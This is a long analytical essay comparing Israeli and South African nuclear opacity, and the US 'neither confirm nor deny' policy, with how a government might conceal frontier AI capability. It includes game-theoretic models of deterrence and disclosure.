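# Nuclear opacity and the concealment of frontier AI capability: where the comparison fails

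## Nuclear silence in Israel and South Africa, and what concealing AI would mean

Nuclear opacity (in Hebrew, *amimut*) is a state's lasting policy of not acknowledging nuclear weapons that others believe it has. Israel has followed such a policy since the 1960s. South Africa built six nuclear devices, stayed vague about them, dismantled them and admitted to them only in 1993. A government might want to follow Israel's example with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so that rivals respect its capability but have no declared one to protest against, copy or attack. Whether it could do so depends on what Israel and South Africa kept quiet about, and on what there is to conceal in AI.

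### Two undeclared arsenals

Israel began its weapons programme in the mid to late 1950s with French technical help. Avner Cohen, the historian who wrote the standard accounts of the programme, writes in *Israel's Nuclear Opacity/Exemption* that Israel secretly assembled its first rudimentary devices on the eve of the June 1967 war. Since the mid-1960s, before these devices existed, Israeli leaders have said, first privately and later in public, that Israel "will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East".

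Israel has never defined "introduce". In November 1968, during talks over the sale of American F-4 aircraft, Ambassador Yitzhak Rabin privately suggested to US officials that a country introduces nuclear weapons by declaring or testing them. On that reading, Israel could build nuclear weapons without breaking its pledge, as long as it neither announced nor tested them. Cohen describes a further understanding that Israel keeps its weapons unassembled, with the nuclear cores separate from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol, in office from 1963 to 1969, had already forbidden a full-yield test. Cohen (2008) explains in *Israel* that a test would have destroyed the pledge's credibility. A secret understanding with the United States in 1969 made the arrangement lasting.

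Because Israel confirms nothing, Cohen calls the core facts of his own history tentative. Expert estimates of the arsenal run from fewer than 100 warheads to as many as 300. Since the technician Mordechai Vanunu's disclosures in 1986, few experts have doubted that the arsenal exists, yet Israeli military censors still make journalists attribute any mention of it to "foreign sources".

South Africa's history is shorter, and its government has disclosed much of it. In *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993), De Klerk told parliament that the government had decided in 1974 to build a "limited nuclear deterrent capability" against a Soviet threat in southern Africa. It planned seven devices and completed six. *South Africa's Nuclear Deterrent Programme and Non-Proliferation Policy* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1993), a paper from a workshop in Zimbabwe the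 next month, describes the devices. They were of the gun type, the simplest design, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. Each was about 1.8 metres long and 65 centimetres across when assembled, but South Africa always stored the components in separate steel vaults. About 400 people worked on the programme at any one time, and roughly 1,000 over its whole life.

South African officials would normally neither confirm nor deny that the deterrent existed. In a grave crisis the government planned to reveal it, though the two official accounts differ on how. De Klerk spoke of a confidential indication to a major power, such as the United States, to persuade it to intervene. The workshop paper describes an underground test with the same purpose. South Africa had begun preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert in 1974 and officially abandoned it in 1977 under American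 and Soviet pressure. By its own account, it never tested a device.

De Klerk became president in 1989, as Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending, and he judged the weapons an obstacle to South Africa's foreign relations. Engineers finished dismantling them by early July 1991. On 10 July the country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all members except the five recognised nuclear powers agree not to have nuclear weapons. De Klerk disclosed the programme on 24 March 1993, some twenty months after the arsenal had ceased to exist. The treaty did not require South Africa to disclose its past weapons, and the workshop paper also attributes the silence to the country's political transition and a fear of harsh treatment while inspectors were preoccupied with Iraq. De Klerk said he spoke because repeated allegations that South Africa was still hiding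 enriched uranium were hurting its civilian nuclear business.

Foreign governments widely believed that Israel had nuclear weapons, but Choi (2017) points out in *Opaque Nuclear Strategy* that they remained unconvinced about South Africa until it disclosed its program.

### Opacity, secrecy, bluff and latency

*Opaque nuclear proliferation* (Cohen and Frankel, 1990) gives the usual account of opacity, as a list of features. An opaque nuclear state conducts no nuclear test, denies that it has nuclear weapons and makes no direct nuclear threats. It publishes no doctrine for using the weapons and does not deploy them with its forces. It allows no open debate about them and keeps the programme separate from the rest of the government and the military. Israel fits this description closely but not perfectly, since it declines to say whether it has nuclear weapons rather than denying that it does.

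Harden (1997), in *Israeli Nuclear Weapons and War in the Middle East*, complained that a list of features is not a definition and that this list combines matters better kept apart: how well a state guards its secrets, what it declares, and how close to readiness it holds its weapons. The complaint is fair, because a state could store its bombs in pieces and announce them, or deploy them and say nothing. But Harden then used "opacity" to mean only the first of these, success in keeping the programme secret. This differs from Cohen's usage and omits what is distinctive about Israel. Secrecy keeps others from knowing or suspecting that the weapons exist, whereas opacity relies on their believing it. The difference matters because, as Harden himself observed, perfectly concealed nuclear weapons have no deterrent value. Israel hides the number, design and location of its warheads, but still gains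 from its enemies' conviction that it has them.

A state can also bluff, leading others to believe it has more capability than it does. Silence can support a bluff as easily as it can hide a bomb, because the state's public position is the same in both cases. Israel used the same formula before and after it had a weapon. Foreign governments were more alarmed about South Africa than its capability warranted, though South Africa showed no clear intent to deceive them. The two superpowers pressed it to abandon the Kalahari site in 1977, but the workshop paper dates its first enrichment of uranium to 1979.

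Nuclear latency is the ability to build a nuclear weapon quickly without having built one. Governments and scholars traditionally counted a state as nuclear from its first test, but the political scientist Jacques Hymans has noted that many analysts now look to an earlier stage, since a state may not need a test to build a working bomb. A state can also claim latency to hide weapons it already has. Before 1993, according to *South Africa comes clean*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, South African spokesmen would admit that the country could build nuclear weapons but not say whether it had, an admission that was true but concealed six finished devices. India and Pakistan said much the same in the years before their open tests of 1998.

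### The American non-answer about ships

The phrase "neither confirm nor deny" is better known from the United States Navy, whose practice differs from Israel's. The rule is to give the same non-answer whether or not the thing asked about exists. The current version, in the Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Guidance for Nuclear Weapon and Radiological Material Incidents* (2023), forbids American officials to confirm or deny the presence of nuclear weapons at any location, even where people think it "known or obvious", but requires a commander to confirm it after an accident that endangers the public. The department says the policy is meant to keep useful information from enemies, strengthen deterrence and protect the weapons from sabotage and terrorism. Kristensen, in *In Warming US-NZ Relations, Outdated Nuclear Policy Remains Unnecessary Irritant*, writes that it emerged in the 1950s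 in response to protests during port visits in Europe, and that its central purpose was always to get American warships into foreign harbours whatever the host's nuclear policy.

The Navy took its nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines in 1992 but kept its rule of neither confirming nor denying their presence. In 2006, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Navy Personnel Ordered Not To Discuss Public Nuclear Policy*, it ordered its personnel not to tell anyone that these vessels carried none, even though the same instruction set out the policy of not deploying them. The rule may soon conceal actual weapons again, because the Navy plans to bring back a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile. Larsen and Wirtz (2025), in *Neither Confirm Nor Deny*, ask whether the Navy should change its declarations in response.

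David Lange's Labour government, elected in New Zealand in July 1984, barred ships that carried nuclear weapons or ran on nuclear power. The United States asked to send the destroyer USS *Buchanan*, which could fire nuclear anti-submarine rockets but, according to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand*, probably had none aboard. The Americans would not say whether it did, and on 4 February 1985 Lange's government turned the ship away. Within days the United States cut its visible military and intelligence ties with New Zealand, and it later withdrew its security guarantee. Stars and Stripes' *US Navy to return to New Zealand after 30-year rift over nukes* (2016) reported that Vice President Joe Biden announced another port call in July 2016.

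New Zealand's dispute with the United States was over whether one ship carried nuclear weapons. Nobody in Wellington doubted that the United States had them, so the American silence was about where the weapons were, while Israel's is about whether it has any. Kristensen points out that the dispute is often misread, because New Zealand planned to judge each ship for itself and announce its conclusion, without insisting on an American answer. The United States objected even to this, since its policy required the host country to keep quiet too.

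### How developers make and release a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of adjustable numbers called weights. Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, build nearly all of these models.

The first stage is pretraining. The developer feeds the network vast quantities of text, code and other data and has it predict what comes next. After each batch, software adjusts the weights to make the predictions slightly more accurate. A large run occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the developer first runs many smaller experiments to choose the data and the design. The run produces a file of weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model and can run it on far fewer chips than the training took.

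A newly pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer shows it examples of good work, rewards the replies that people or other models prefer, and trains it on many problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. This can greatly improve a model's abilities without another pretraining run, so one expensive run may yield several models of different strength.

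Testing goes on throughout. Staff measure the model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, and specialists look for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers or helping to make a biological weapon. Sometimes the developer lets a government institute or an independent evaluator test it too. The results vary with the tools, time and computing power that the testers allow. A good score is therefore lower-bound evidence, because it shows that the model can do at least this much but not how much more it could do with a better set-up.

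Staff may also use an unreleased model, one the developer has not offered to customers, to write the company's software, run experiments and produce training data for its successor. The developer could use the model this way for months before selling it, or never sell it at all.

When a company releases a model, it usually keeps the weights private, and customers send requests to its servers through an app or a programming interface. Some developers publish the weights instead, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run and modify the model. A company can also admit a few chosen customers first, sell a smaller and cheaper version, or add filters that block certain requests, so the public product may be much weaker than the model its own engineers use. The release gap is the difference, in time or capability, between a developer's best unreleased model and its best public one. A government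 that wanted to hide its most advanced AI would have to widen that gap or run a project with no public product.

### What a state could hide

A bomb programme offers a government several facts to conceal, and an AI programme offers at least five:

- The existence of the project. The government could train models in a military or intelligence facility, or inside a company under a classified contract, and never mention it.
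- Its size, meaning the chips, electricity, money and people behind it. In the nuclear case this is the part of Israel's secret that has held up best, as the spread in the warhead estimates suggests.
- The capability of its models. The government could admit to a large project and withhold all test results, or publish those of a weaker model.
- The methods that produced them: the data, the network design and the training techniques. South Africa kept this part of its secret when it gave up the rest. De Klerk told the world about the bombs after an independent auditor had satisfied himself that the design information no longer existed.
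- The uses to which it puts them, such as reading intercepted messages, attacking computer networks, planning military operations or speeding up AI research itself.

A government can hide any of these while disclosing others. AI companies routinely advertise what their models can do but keep their training methods secret. A defence ministry that boasts of its AI but will not name the units that rely on it is following the US Navy's rule about ships. This is fairly easy to do, since the ministry has already admitted that it has the AI. Capability is harder to keep ambiguous, because it comes closest to what Israel refuses to discuss.

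Hiding all five completely would be secrecy, and it would not reproduce Israel's position, because a model can't deter rivals who don't suspect it exists. South Africa's planners understood this about their own devices, so their strategy ended in a signal to Washington. Total secrecy might appeal more to the owner of an AI system than to the owner of a bomb. An unsuspected bomb does almost nothing for a state until the state uses or reveals it, but an unsuspected model could already be finding flaws in an adversary's software or designing weapons. Some governments may find that reason enough to keep AI secret. For opacity, rival governments would have to believe, on decent evidence, that a state had AI well beyond anything on sale, and act on that belief, while the state neither confirmed it nor gave them proof.

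## Why Israel's silence lasted

Israel has kept silent about its nuclear weapons for some sixty years, under eleven American presidents and through several wars. It could hardly have done so without the United States, which by 1969 knew enough to expose the programme but decided not to. Many of the papers in which American officials argued over that decision are now public, and they are the best evidence of what allows nuclear opacity to last.

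### Two meanings of "introduce"

In 1968 Israel wanted to buy 50 F-4 Phantom jets from the United States. The NPT had just opened for signature, and according to *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006), American officials thought the sale was their last good chance to make Israel sign. Paul Warnke, the assistant secretary of defense who led the American negotiators, also wanted to know what Israel's pledge not to "introduce" nuclear weapons ruled out.

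Warnke first tried to make it verifiable. Americans already visited Dimona, Israel's reactor site in the Negev desert, every year, and his draft agreement would apparently have extended these visits to other research sites. Rabin turned the draft down on 8 November. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records him saying that Israel had not come "to mortgage the sovereignty of the State of Israel", even for 50 Phantoms. He also disliked the word "inspect", because he considered visitors guests, and Warnke offered to write "visit" instead. Israeli representatives then appealed to the White House, which had Warnke drop the draft within days, as the National Security Archive recounts in *The Battle over the NPT*.

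Rabin and Warnke met again on 12 November and argued about definitions. Rabin defended his narrow reading, under which only a test or a declaration counted, by arguing that an untested device is not yet a weapon. Warnke answered that the United States had not tested the Hiroshima bomb before using it, and that having the physical components was enough. Burr and Cohen (2014), in *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969 that Israeli Nuclear Program is…*, add that Rabin presented his definition as a "personal" view drawn from his military experience, which left his government free to disown it. Two months earlier, Deputy Prime Minister Yigal Allon had told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that Israel had no nuclear weapons, as if Israel accepted the American reading of the pledge.

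They never resolved the disagreement, but they exchanged letters that let each government state its position without endorsing the other's. Rabin repeated the old pledge and promised not to use American aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. Warnke wrote in his letter, reprinted in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, that "physical possession and control of nuclear arms" would count as introducing them. When Rabin worried that one sentence implied Israeli agreement, Warnke agreed to change it.

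By then Warnke had concluded from Rabin's insistence on so narrow a definition that Israel already had the bomb. Some CIA officials had believed this since 1966, and the agency had told President Lyndon Johnson that summer, but nobody had told Warnke or Rusk.

### What Washington wanted in 1969

After Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, Warnke stayed on for a few weeks and urged the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, to put heavy pressure on Israel. In April Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a secret study of the options. From the outset he treated the spread of knowledge about the bomb as a separate problem from the bomb itself. He suggested that the study consider one case in which the United States, but not the Arab states, knew that Israel had completed a device, and another in which both knew that Israel was ready to deploy. His order is in the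 same declassified file as *Israel's Nuclear Program* (1969), a report to Nixon from Under Secretary of State Elliot Richardson.

The State and Defense departments agreed that Israel should sign the NPT and stop short of building a nuclear weapon. Defense wanted to threaten to withhold conventional arms, and it put the chance of avoiding a public confrontation at about 75 per cent. State feared that such a threat would speed up Israel's move towards nuclear weapons and use up influence that Washington needed for an Arab-Israeli peace. On 14 July David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, warned that without pressure the United States would be joining "a conspiracy with Israel".

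Kissinger's memorandum to Nixon, drafted around 19 July, set a lower goal. He still hoped for Israel's signature and a pledge that excluded possession, but he thought public knowledge of the weapons was "almost as dangerous as possession itself". At a minimum, he thought, the United States needed to keep Israeli possession "from becoming an established international fact". If the Arab states learned of the bomb, they would press the Soviet Union to help them match it. The Americans doubted that Moscow wanted to pay for this, so the Soviets too might "have an incentive not to know", according to the papers quoted by Fox News.

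Pressuring Israel carried its own risk, according to a passage quoted in Israel365 News' *Declassified Nixon-era Documents Show US Eager to Curb Israeli Nuclear Ambitions*. If Washington held back the Phantoms, Israel's supporters would demand a reason, and the administration could not defend its decision without making Israel's weapons public. According to Ynetnews, Kissinger also told Nixon that the Israelis interpreted their promise as allowing them to possess nuclear weapons as long as they did not test, deploy or publicise them.

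The standing of this memorandum is uncertain, though many accounts treat it as the origin of American policy. Its cover text is undated. The enclosures are dated 19 July, but The Washington Times (2009) dates the memorandum to 7 July. Burr and Cohen found nothing in the file to prove that Nixon received it, so although it is good evidence of how his closest adviser reasoned, it is weaker evidence of why Nixon decided as he did.

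### A meeting without minutes

On 29 July Richardson and Packard asked Rabin where Israel stood on the NPT, whether it would confirm that not introducing nuclear weapons meant not possessing them, and whether it would refrain from producing or deploying its Jericho missile. Rabin answered none of these questions. Nixon had already indicated that he was "leery" of using the Phantoms as leverage, so Richardson had no threat to back the requests. Rabin later suggested leaving the matter until Prime Minister Golda Meir's visit.

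Meir and Nixon met alone in the Oval Office on 26 September 1969. The State Department had advised beforehand that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb", in which case it was too late to ask for a promise not to possess one. Burr and Cohen know of no record in either country's national archives of what the two leaders agreed. Nixon told his ambassador in Tel Aviv that he had dictated a record. When officials asked Kissinger for it, he wrote on their request that he had never seen it. Meir refused for the rest of her life to quote the conversation.

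Historians have therefore inferred the agreement from what the two governments did next. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) concludes from later documents that Meir promised not to test nuclear weapons, declare them or make them visible, and that the White House in return decided to "stand down" from its pressure on Israel.

The American half of this explanation is well supported. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that, in light of the Nixon-Meir conversation, Israel would not sign the NPT, and Washington stopped pressing the issue. The White House also ended the visits to Dimona without telling the officials who arranged them, and in June a member of the State Department's Israel desk was still trying to schedule the next one.

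The account of Israel's side relies more on inference. Richardson recorded Rabin's belated reply to the three requests in October. Rabin said that Israel would not deploy missiles for at least three years. He defined "introduction" as "the transformation from a non-nuclear weapon country into a nuclear weapon country", and pointed out that he had taken his terms from the NPT. Under that treaty, a nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a device before 1967, so Israel could build any number of bombs without becoming one. Richardson told Nixon that the answer did not directly meet the American request. Kissinger recommended accepting it anyway, because the administration could then say for the record that it had Israel's assurance.

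Cohen and Burr suggest, in what they call informed speculation, that Meir probably acknowledged to Nixon that Israel already had a weapons capability. Their "understanding" may also have been less of a deal than the word implies, if the two leaders simply found that neither wanted to press the subject. Either way, each government afterwards behaved as though it could count on the other.

### What the arrangement rested on

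Rabin and Warnke never agreed on what "introduce" meant, but both their definitions covered testing a bomb or announcing one. If Israel did either, everyone would know at once. Possession, where Warnke wanted to draw the line, is much harder to establish. The American team that visited Dimona in July 1969 complained that Israeli restrictions had prevented a full examination. No American visitor ever found the underground plant that made plutonium for the bombs. Israeli officials walled off the lift to it before the visitors arrived, according to a 2024 documentary described in Egypt Independent's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026), a CNN report.

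Israel has also visibly stayed on the permitted side of that line. Other governments could watch for a nuclear test and see none, which helped Washington justify its silence. This restraint meant that Israel had to rely on designs it had never tested at full yield, but it did not stop Israel from continuing to build weapons.

Opacity then depended on people abroad believing in the arsenal while no government confirmed it. When a congressman asked the State Department in 1975 what it knew, the CIA was prepared to acknowledge that it believed Israel had produced nuclear weapons. State Department officials wanted a vaguer reply because they feared that such a statement, if leaked, "would have the effect of fact". Private estimates don't have that effect. In November 2026 two researchers at the Federation of American Scientists again put the arsenal at 90 warheads, as The Jerusalem Post reported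 in *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction*, and no government had to respond. Israeli leaders even joke about the arsenal. In July 2026 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu spoke of a "textile factory" meeting with the head of the country's atomic energy commission, a reference to an Israeli official's 1960 claim to American diplomats that the building site at Dimona was a textile factory.

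A single institution, the Israeli state, runs the reactor, holds the weapons and employs or has employed nearly everyone with first-hand knowledge of them. Its military censor works under emergency regulations that Britain issued for Palestine in 1945. The requirement that journalists cite "foreign sources" serves to stop Israeli newspapers from publishing anything that looks like confirmation. It does little to keep Israelis ignorant, since they can read those sources themselves. Much of the remaining silence comes from custom. Politicians avoid the subject without being told to, and the Knesset, Israel's parliament, held its first open debate on nuclear weapons only in February 2000.

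This control has sometimes failed, but the policy has survived. Most experts believed Vanunu, but he was a technician and could not speak for the government. In 2006, Prime Minister Ehud Olmert appeared to include Israel in a list of nuclear powers during a German television interview. His office denied that he had confirmed anything, and Israel's official position did not change.

Such a denial works only if other governments are willing to leave it unchallenged. The United States did so partly for its own sake. The State Department had warned Nixon that if Israel became known as a nuclear power, most of the world would hold Washington responsible, however unfairly. American officials assumed that Moscow would rather not know either. These papers show only what Washington supposed about the Soviet and Arab side, but the supposition is reasonable, because a government that officially knows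 about a neighbour's bomb has to explain to its own people what it is doing about it.

Finally, a nuclear weapon keeps most of its value while it is hidden. At a White House review in June 1969, the CIA's representative said that Israel had 11 missiles and would have 25 to 30 by the end of 1970, ten of them reportedly with nuclear warheads. Ten working warheads could destroy much the same cities today, even though other states have built new weapons since. The arsenal needs upkeep, and satellite images show substantial new construction at Dimona, though its purpose is unconfirmed. But Israel has never had to sell, demonstrate or use its weapons to benefit from them. None of the American officials of 1969 listed this as a condition, probably because they could take it for granted with bombs.

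### South Africa, Pakistan and what was necessary

South Africa had some of these advantages: a single government controlled the secret, kept it well, and never tested a device. But it had no patron willing to ignore its program, as the superpowers' reaction to the Kalahari site showed. Foreign governments were also less sure of its bombs than of Israel's, so its posture was closer to ordinary secrecy than to opacity.

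The lack of a patron did not end South Africa's secrecy, since De Klerk had other reasons for giving up the weapons and disclosing them. South Africa shows that a state can hide a small arsenal for over a decade without a friendly great power. It is unknown whether South Africa could also have kept a arsenal that was widely believed to exist but never confirmed for half a century, because it never tried. Its last months of silence show that such unproven belief can harm a state, because once the weapons were gone, the government could not easily persuade anyone that it had nothing left to hide.

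Pakistan is a better test of how much a patron contributes to a state's nuclear silence. A 1985 American law made aid to Pakistan conditional on a yearly statement by the president that it had no nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush made that statement while they needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. In 1990, after the Soviet army had left, Bush declined to make it, and the aid stopped. Pakistan still announced no weapon for almost eight years after losing American tolerance. It ended its silence only in May 1998, when it tested less than three weeks after its rival India had.

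So few cases support only rough conclusions about which conditions are necessary. Two seem indispensable: outsiders must believe the state has the capability, because secrecy alone deters no one, and the capability must keep its value while hidden, because otherwise the state would have little reason to stay quiet. A recognisable line and visible restraint matter nearly as much, because other governments can keep acting as if nothing has happened only while nothing conspicuous happens.

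The reluctance of outsiders to press a state affects the penalties for silence more than whether silence is possible. Pakistan lost its American aid and still stayed silent. Israel has faced very few penalties, and it is hard to imagine its policy lasting sixty years under the ones Pakistan faced. The essential part of owning the secret is that no one outside a small official circle can confirm it with authority. Censorship has helped the Israeli government, but Vanunu's case suggests that opacity can survive a serious failure of censorship.

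### The case for ending it

Cohen has come to think that Israel should move beyond this bargain. In his 2010 book *The Worst-Kept Secret*, he argues that the policy is an anachronism. It made sense in 1969, when Israel's status was uncertain and the NPT was new, but makes less sense now that everyone takes the arsenal for granted. He also considers it undemocratic, because Israelis cannot openly debate their state's most destructive weapons, and a government that does not admit to an arsenal cannot properly account for it to the public.

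American legislators made a similar complaint during the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran. In May, Representative Joaquin Castro and 29 other House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, asking him to end the official silence. They argued that Congress could not judge the danger of escalation while the government refused to acknowledge the nuclear weapons of a country fighting at America's side (Office of Congressman Joaquin Castro, *Congressman Castro Leads Group of 30 Lawmakers in Demanding End to Ambiguity*, 2026). Rostampour (2026), in *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons*, calls the letter a rare congressional challenge to the policy.

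Some Israeli strategists want more openness to make Israel's nuclear threat more credible. In June, the BESA Center (2026), an Israeli think tank, published a call for a prompt but gradual move from deliberate ambiguity to "selective nuclear disclosure", so that Israel could deter Iran and its allied armed groups more explicitly.

Israeli defenders of the policy reply that it works. Israel's enemies already believe the arsenal exists, so a declaration would add little deterrence and would give every government in the region a reason to respond. The American strategist Matthew Kroenig told CNN that an announcement could increase the pressure on other countries to follow. It could also bring sanctions or limits on arms sales, because American law penalises countries that acquire the bomb outside the NPT. Defenders can answer the charge that the policy is undemocratic by saying that elected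 governments of left and right have kept it and that most Israelis have supported it.

Defenders of Israel's silence are right that official acknowledgement would change other governments' choices, as Kissinger also argued. Their answer to Cohen's complaint about democracy is weaker. Public support for a policy means less when the public is not allowed to hear the facts it needs to judge it. Silence also has not kept the region free of nuclear ambitions, as the war with Iran shows.

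For now the policy stands. At a hearing in June, Castro asked Rubio about Israel's weapons. Rubio said that "most of the world assesses that they do" exist, perhaps the frankest public answer any American diplomat has given. But he was reporting what others believed, and according to Maariv's *חבר הקונגרס לוחץ על מרקו רוביו* (2026) he refused to change the policy. In Washington, Democrats in Congress, at least, have become less willing to overlook the weapons. In late November Israel was still neither confirming nor denying that it had them, and it has still not tested one.

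Put generally enough to apply to frontier AI, the conditions behind Israel's long silence are these:

1. There is a line that all parties recognise, so that everyone would know if the state crossed it.
2. The state holds back from that line, and outsiders can see that it does.
3. Other governments believe that the capability exists, but have no official proof of it.
4. The secret has one owner, whose control censorship and custom support, and nobody else can confirm it with authority.
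5. The outsiders who could force the matter into the open prefer not to.
6. The capability keeps its value while it stays hidden.

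## A weapon one has or lacks, and a capability that comes in degrees

Estimates of Israel's nuclear arsenal vary widely, but the uncertainty has done little to weaken its deterrent, because other governments mainly need to know whether Israel could destroy one of their cities. Every major power already has some AI, however, so a rival needs to know how good a state's best AI is, which is harder to judge.

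### Why a rough guess is enough with a bomb

Suppose a government is deciding whether to attack a neighbour that may have a nuclear weapon. An attack would gain it 10 if the neighbour is unarmed and lose it 100 if the neighbour is armed. If the government puts the chance of a weapon at *p*, it expects to gain 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which is 10 − 110*p*. This is positive only when *p* is below 1/11, so the government holds back if it thinks the chance is above about 9 per cent.

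An attacker is deterred when it thinks the probability that the defender has a weapon is above a tipping point. If the attacker would gain *G* by attacking an unarmed defender and lose *L* by attacking an armed one, the tipping point is *G*/(*G* + *L*). A more destructive weapon increases *L*, so the defender has to supply less evidence of it. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 1,000, a chance of 1 in 101 would be enough. More evidence doesn't change the attacker's behaviour above the tipping point. If the tipping point is below 20 per cent, an attacker who thinks a weapon 20 per cent likely behaves like one who is certain of it. Israel's enemies have put the probability far above any plausible tipping point since at least 1986.

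This calculation applies only to an attacker who is tempted by weakness. Some governments attack because they fear the other side is strong, and the defender also has to decide whether to build the weapon.

### Ambiguity in place of weapons

Deterrence theory normally predicts that a well-armed state will advertise its strength. *Baliga and Sjostrom on strategic ambiguity and arms proliferation* (2008), a blog post about a seminar at Columbia University, therefore singles out Israel as a puzzle. The paper discussed there, *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), by the economists Baliga and Sjöström, models a game between a big power, A, and a small one, B.

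B first decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. Only B learns the outcome. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes, and A decides whether to attack. Leaving aside what B spends on the programme and on inspections, the payoffs are these:

| | B is armed | B is unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | A gets *a* − *c*; B gets γ − α | A gets *a*; B gets −α |
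| A holds back | A gets −*d*; B gets δ | Both get 0 |

Here *a* is A's gain from attacking, which only A knows, and *c* is the damage B's weapons do to A in a war. An attack does harm α to B, and B's weapons are worth γ to B in defending itself. If A leaves an armed B alone, A loses *d*, and B may get a peacetime benefit δ.

B is probably a normal state, but it may be a reckless one that would share its weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can't tell A which kind B is. A reckless B makes *d* much larger. A may be a dove that never wants to attack, a hawk that always does, or an opportunist, for which *a* is above zero but below *c* minus the average value of *d*. An opportunist attacks an unarmed B and leaves an armed one alone, unless it has reason to think B is reckless.

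If B always reveals whether it has weapons, opportunists attack it whenever it has none, so B always starts a programme. If B never reveals anything, opportunists have to guess, and some of them don't attack a B that has nothing. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt". It gives B less reason to build weapons, and over a range of costs a normal B will only sometimes try. B can't stop trying altogether, because A would then know that a silent B was unarmed. With the figures used earlier, the attacker holds back as long as more than one silent state in 11 is armed, so one real arsenal could protect ten silent states.

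Whether A benefits from ambiguity about B's weapons depends on how much the programme costs B, relative to its chance of success and the defensive value of the weapons. If the cost is very high, B won't build weapons even when inspectors can see everything, so A gains nothing from ambiguity. If it is very low, B will probably build them anyway, and an opportunistic A would rather have inspections so that it knows when to attack. In between, every type of A is better off letting B stay silent, because B then arms less often. B may be worse off, since some opportunists will risk attacking when B is armed, which open disclosure would have deterred them from doing.

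The paper's example is Saddam Hussein, who had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s and none by the end of the decade. He refused to remove the doubt about whether he still had them because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies. The doubt did not deter the United States, which invaded in 2003 over weapons he no longer had. Baliga and Sjöström allow for such an attacker, a "tough dove" that would leave an unarmed state alone but strike an armed one that might be reckless.

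The game-theoretic account fits Israel less well. Israel did build the bomb, and in the game, if player B has weapons, it keeps quiet because showing them might make it look reckless. The American papers of 1969 suggest a different worry, that the Arab states and Moscow would be forced to respond if Israel's bomb became officially known.

For AI, the model's more important limitation is that it treats B as either armed or unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström note that real weapons programmes have several steps, and that a state that has completed only some of them may invite a pre-emptive attack, whereas a finished and sufficiently powerful weapon makes an attack unlikely. They left that problem to later work. A frontier AI project has no final step after which its owner is safe, so it is always partway through.

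### Why silence unravels on a scale

Suppose now that capability runs from 0 to 100. A rival is considering an attack that would gain it 10 points, minus the defender's lead in AI capability. If the rival thinks the lead is somewhere between 0 and 16 points, it expects a lead of 8 and a gain of 2, so it attacks. If it thinks the lead is between 0 and 30, it expects a lead of 15 and a loss of 5, so it holds back. The rival is sure in both cases that the defender is ahead, and its decision depends on how large it thinks the lead is. A state that relied on AI for deterrence would therefore have to convey roughly how capable its AI was.

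Silence conveys this badly. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why in separate 1981 papers on sellers who know the quality of their goods better than buyers do. Their argument requires two main assumptions: that anyone can prove their strength without giving anything up, and that being thought stronger is always an advantage.

If many actors are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 100 and all stay silent, observers will assume each is average, at 50. Every actor above 50 then gains by proving its true level, so it does. Those still silent lie between 0 and 50, so observers lower their guess to 25. Actors above 25 then prove their levels, the guess falls to 12.5, and this continues until only the actor at zero has nothing to gain by speaking. Observers therefore come to treat silence as a sign of weakness.

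If actors lose something by proving their level, the unravelling stops early. Suppose that proof lowers an actor's payoff by 10 points. When everyone below some level *t* is silent, observers guess *t*/2, and the actor at *t* is indifferent between silence and proof if *t* − 10 = *t*/2. That gives *t* = 20, so the weakest fifth stay silent. If the loss is 50 points, nobody offers proof. An AI developer might have to reveal something about its methods to prove its level. Real observers may also fail to follow the reasoning to its end. Even so, a developer that wants customers or investors is under pressure to prove its level.

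Baliga and Sjöström avoid the unravelling only because they assume that A fears a reckless owner of weapons more than it fears fighting one. They show that without this assumption, full disclosure is the only equilibrium, as in Grossman's work.

### When the strongest have reason to hide

Now suppose that rivals would sabotage any project they knew to be above 80. An actor at 95 would no longer want to prove its level. But if every actor at or below 80 still proved theirs, rivals would know that any silent actor was above 80 and would sabotage it. Actors above 80 can therefore hide their levels only if some weaker actors also stay silent.

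Some weak actors will, because the presence of very strong actors among the silent raises what observers expect of all of them. Say that everyone below *t* and everyone above 80 keeps quiet. The weak ones average *t*/2 and the strong ones 90. An actor at *t* is indifferent when its own level equals the average of the whole silent group:

*t* = (*t* × *t*/2 + 20 × 90) / (*t* + 20)

The solution is about 43, so actors below 43 or above 80 stay silent, while those in between prove what they can do. An observer can therefore no longer take silence as a sign of weakness, and should put the chance that a silent actor's project is above 80 at 20 in 63, just under a third. The arrangement holds if rivals need a higher chance than that before they turn to sabotage. If one in four is enough for them, weak actors will hurry to prove how weak they are, and silence will no longer conceal the strong ones.

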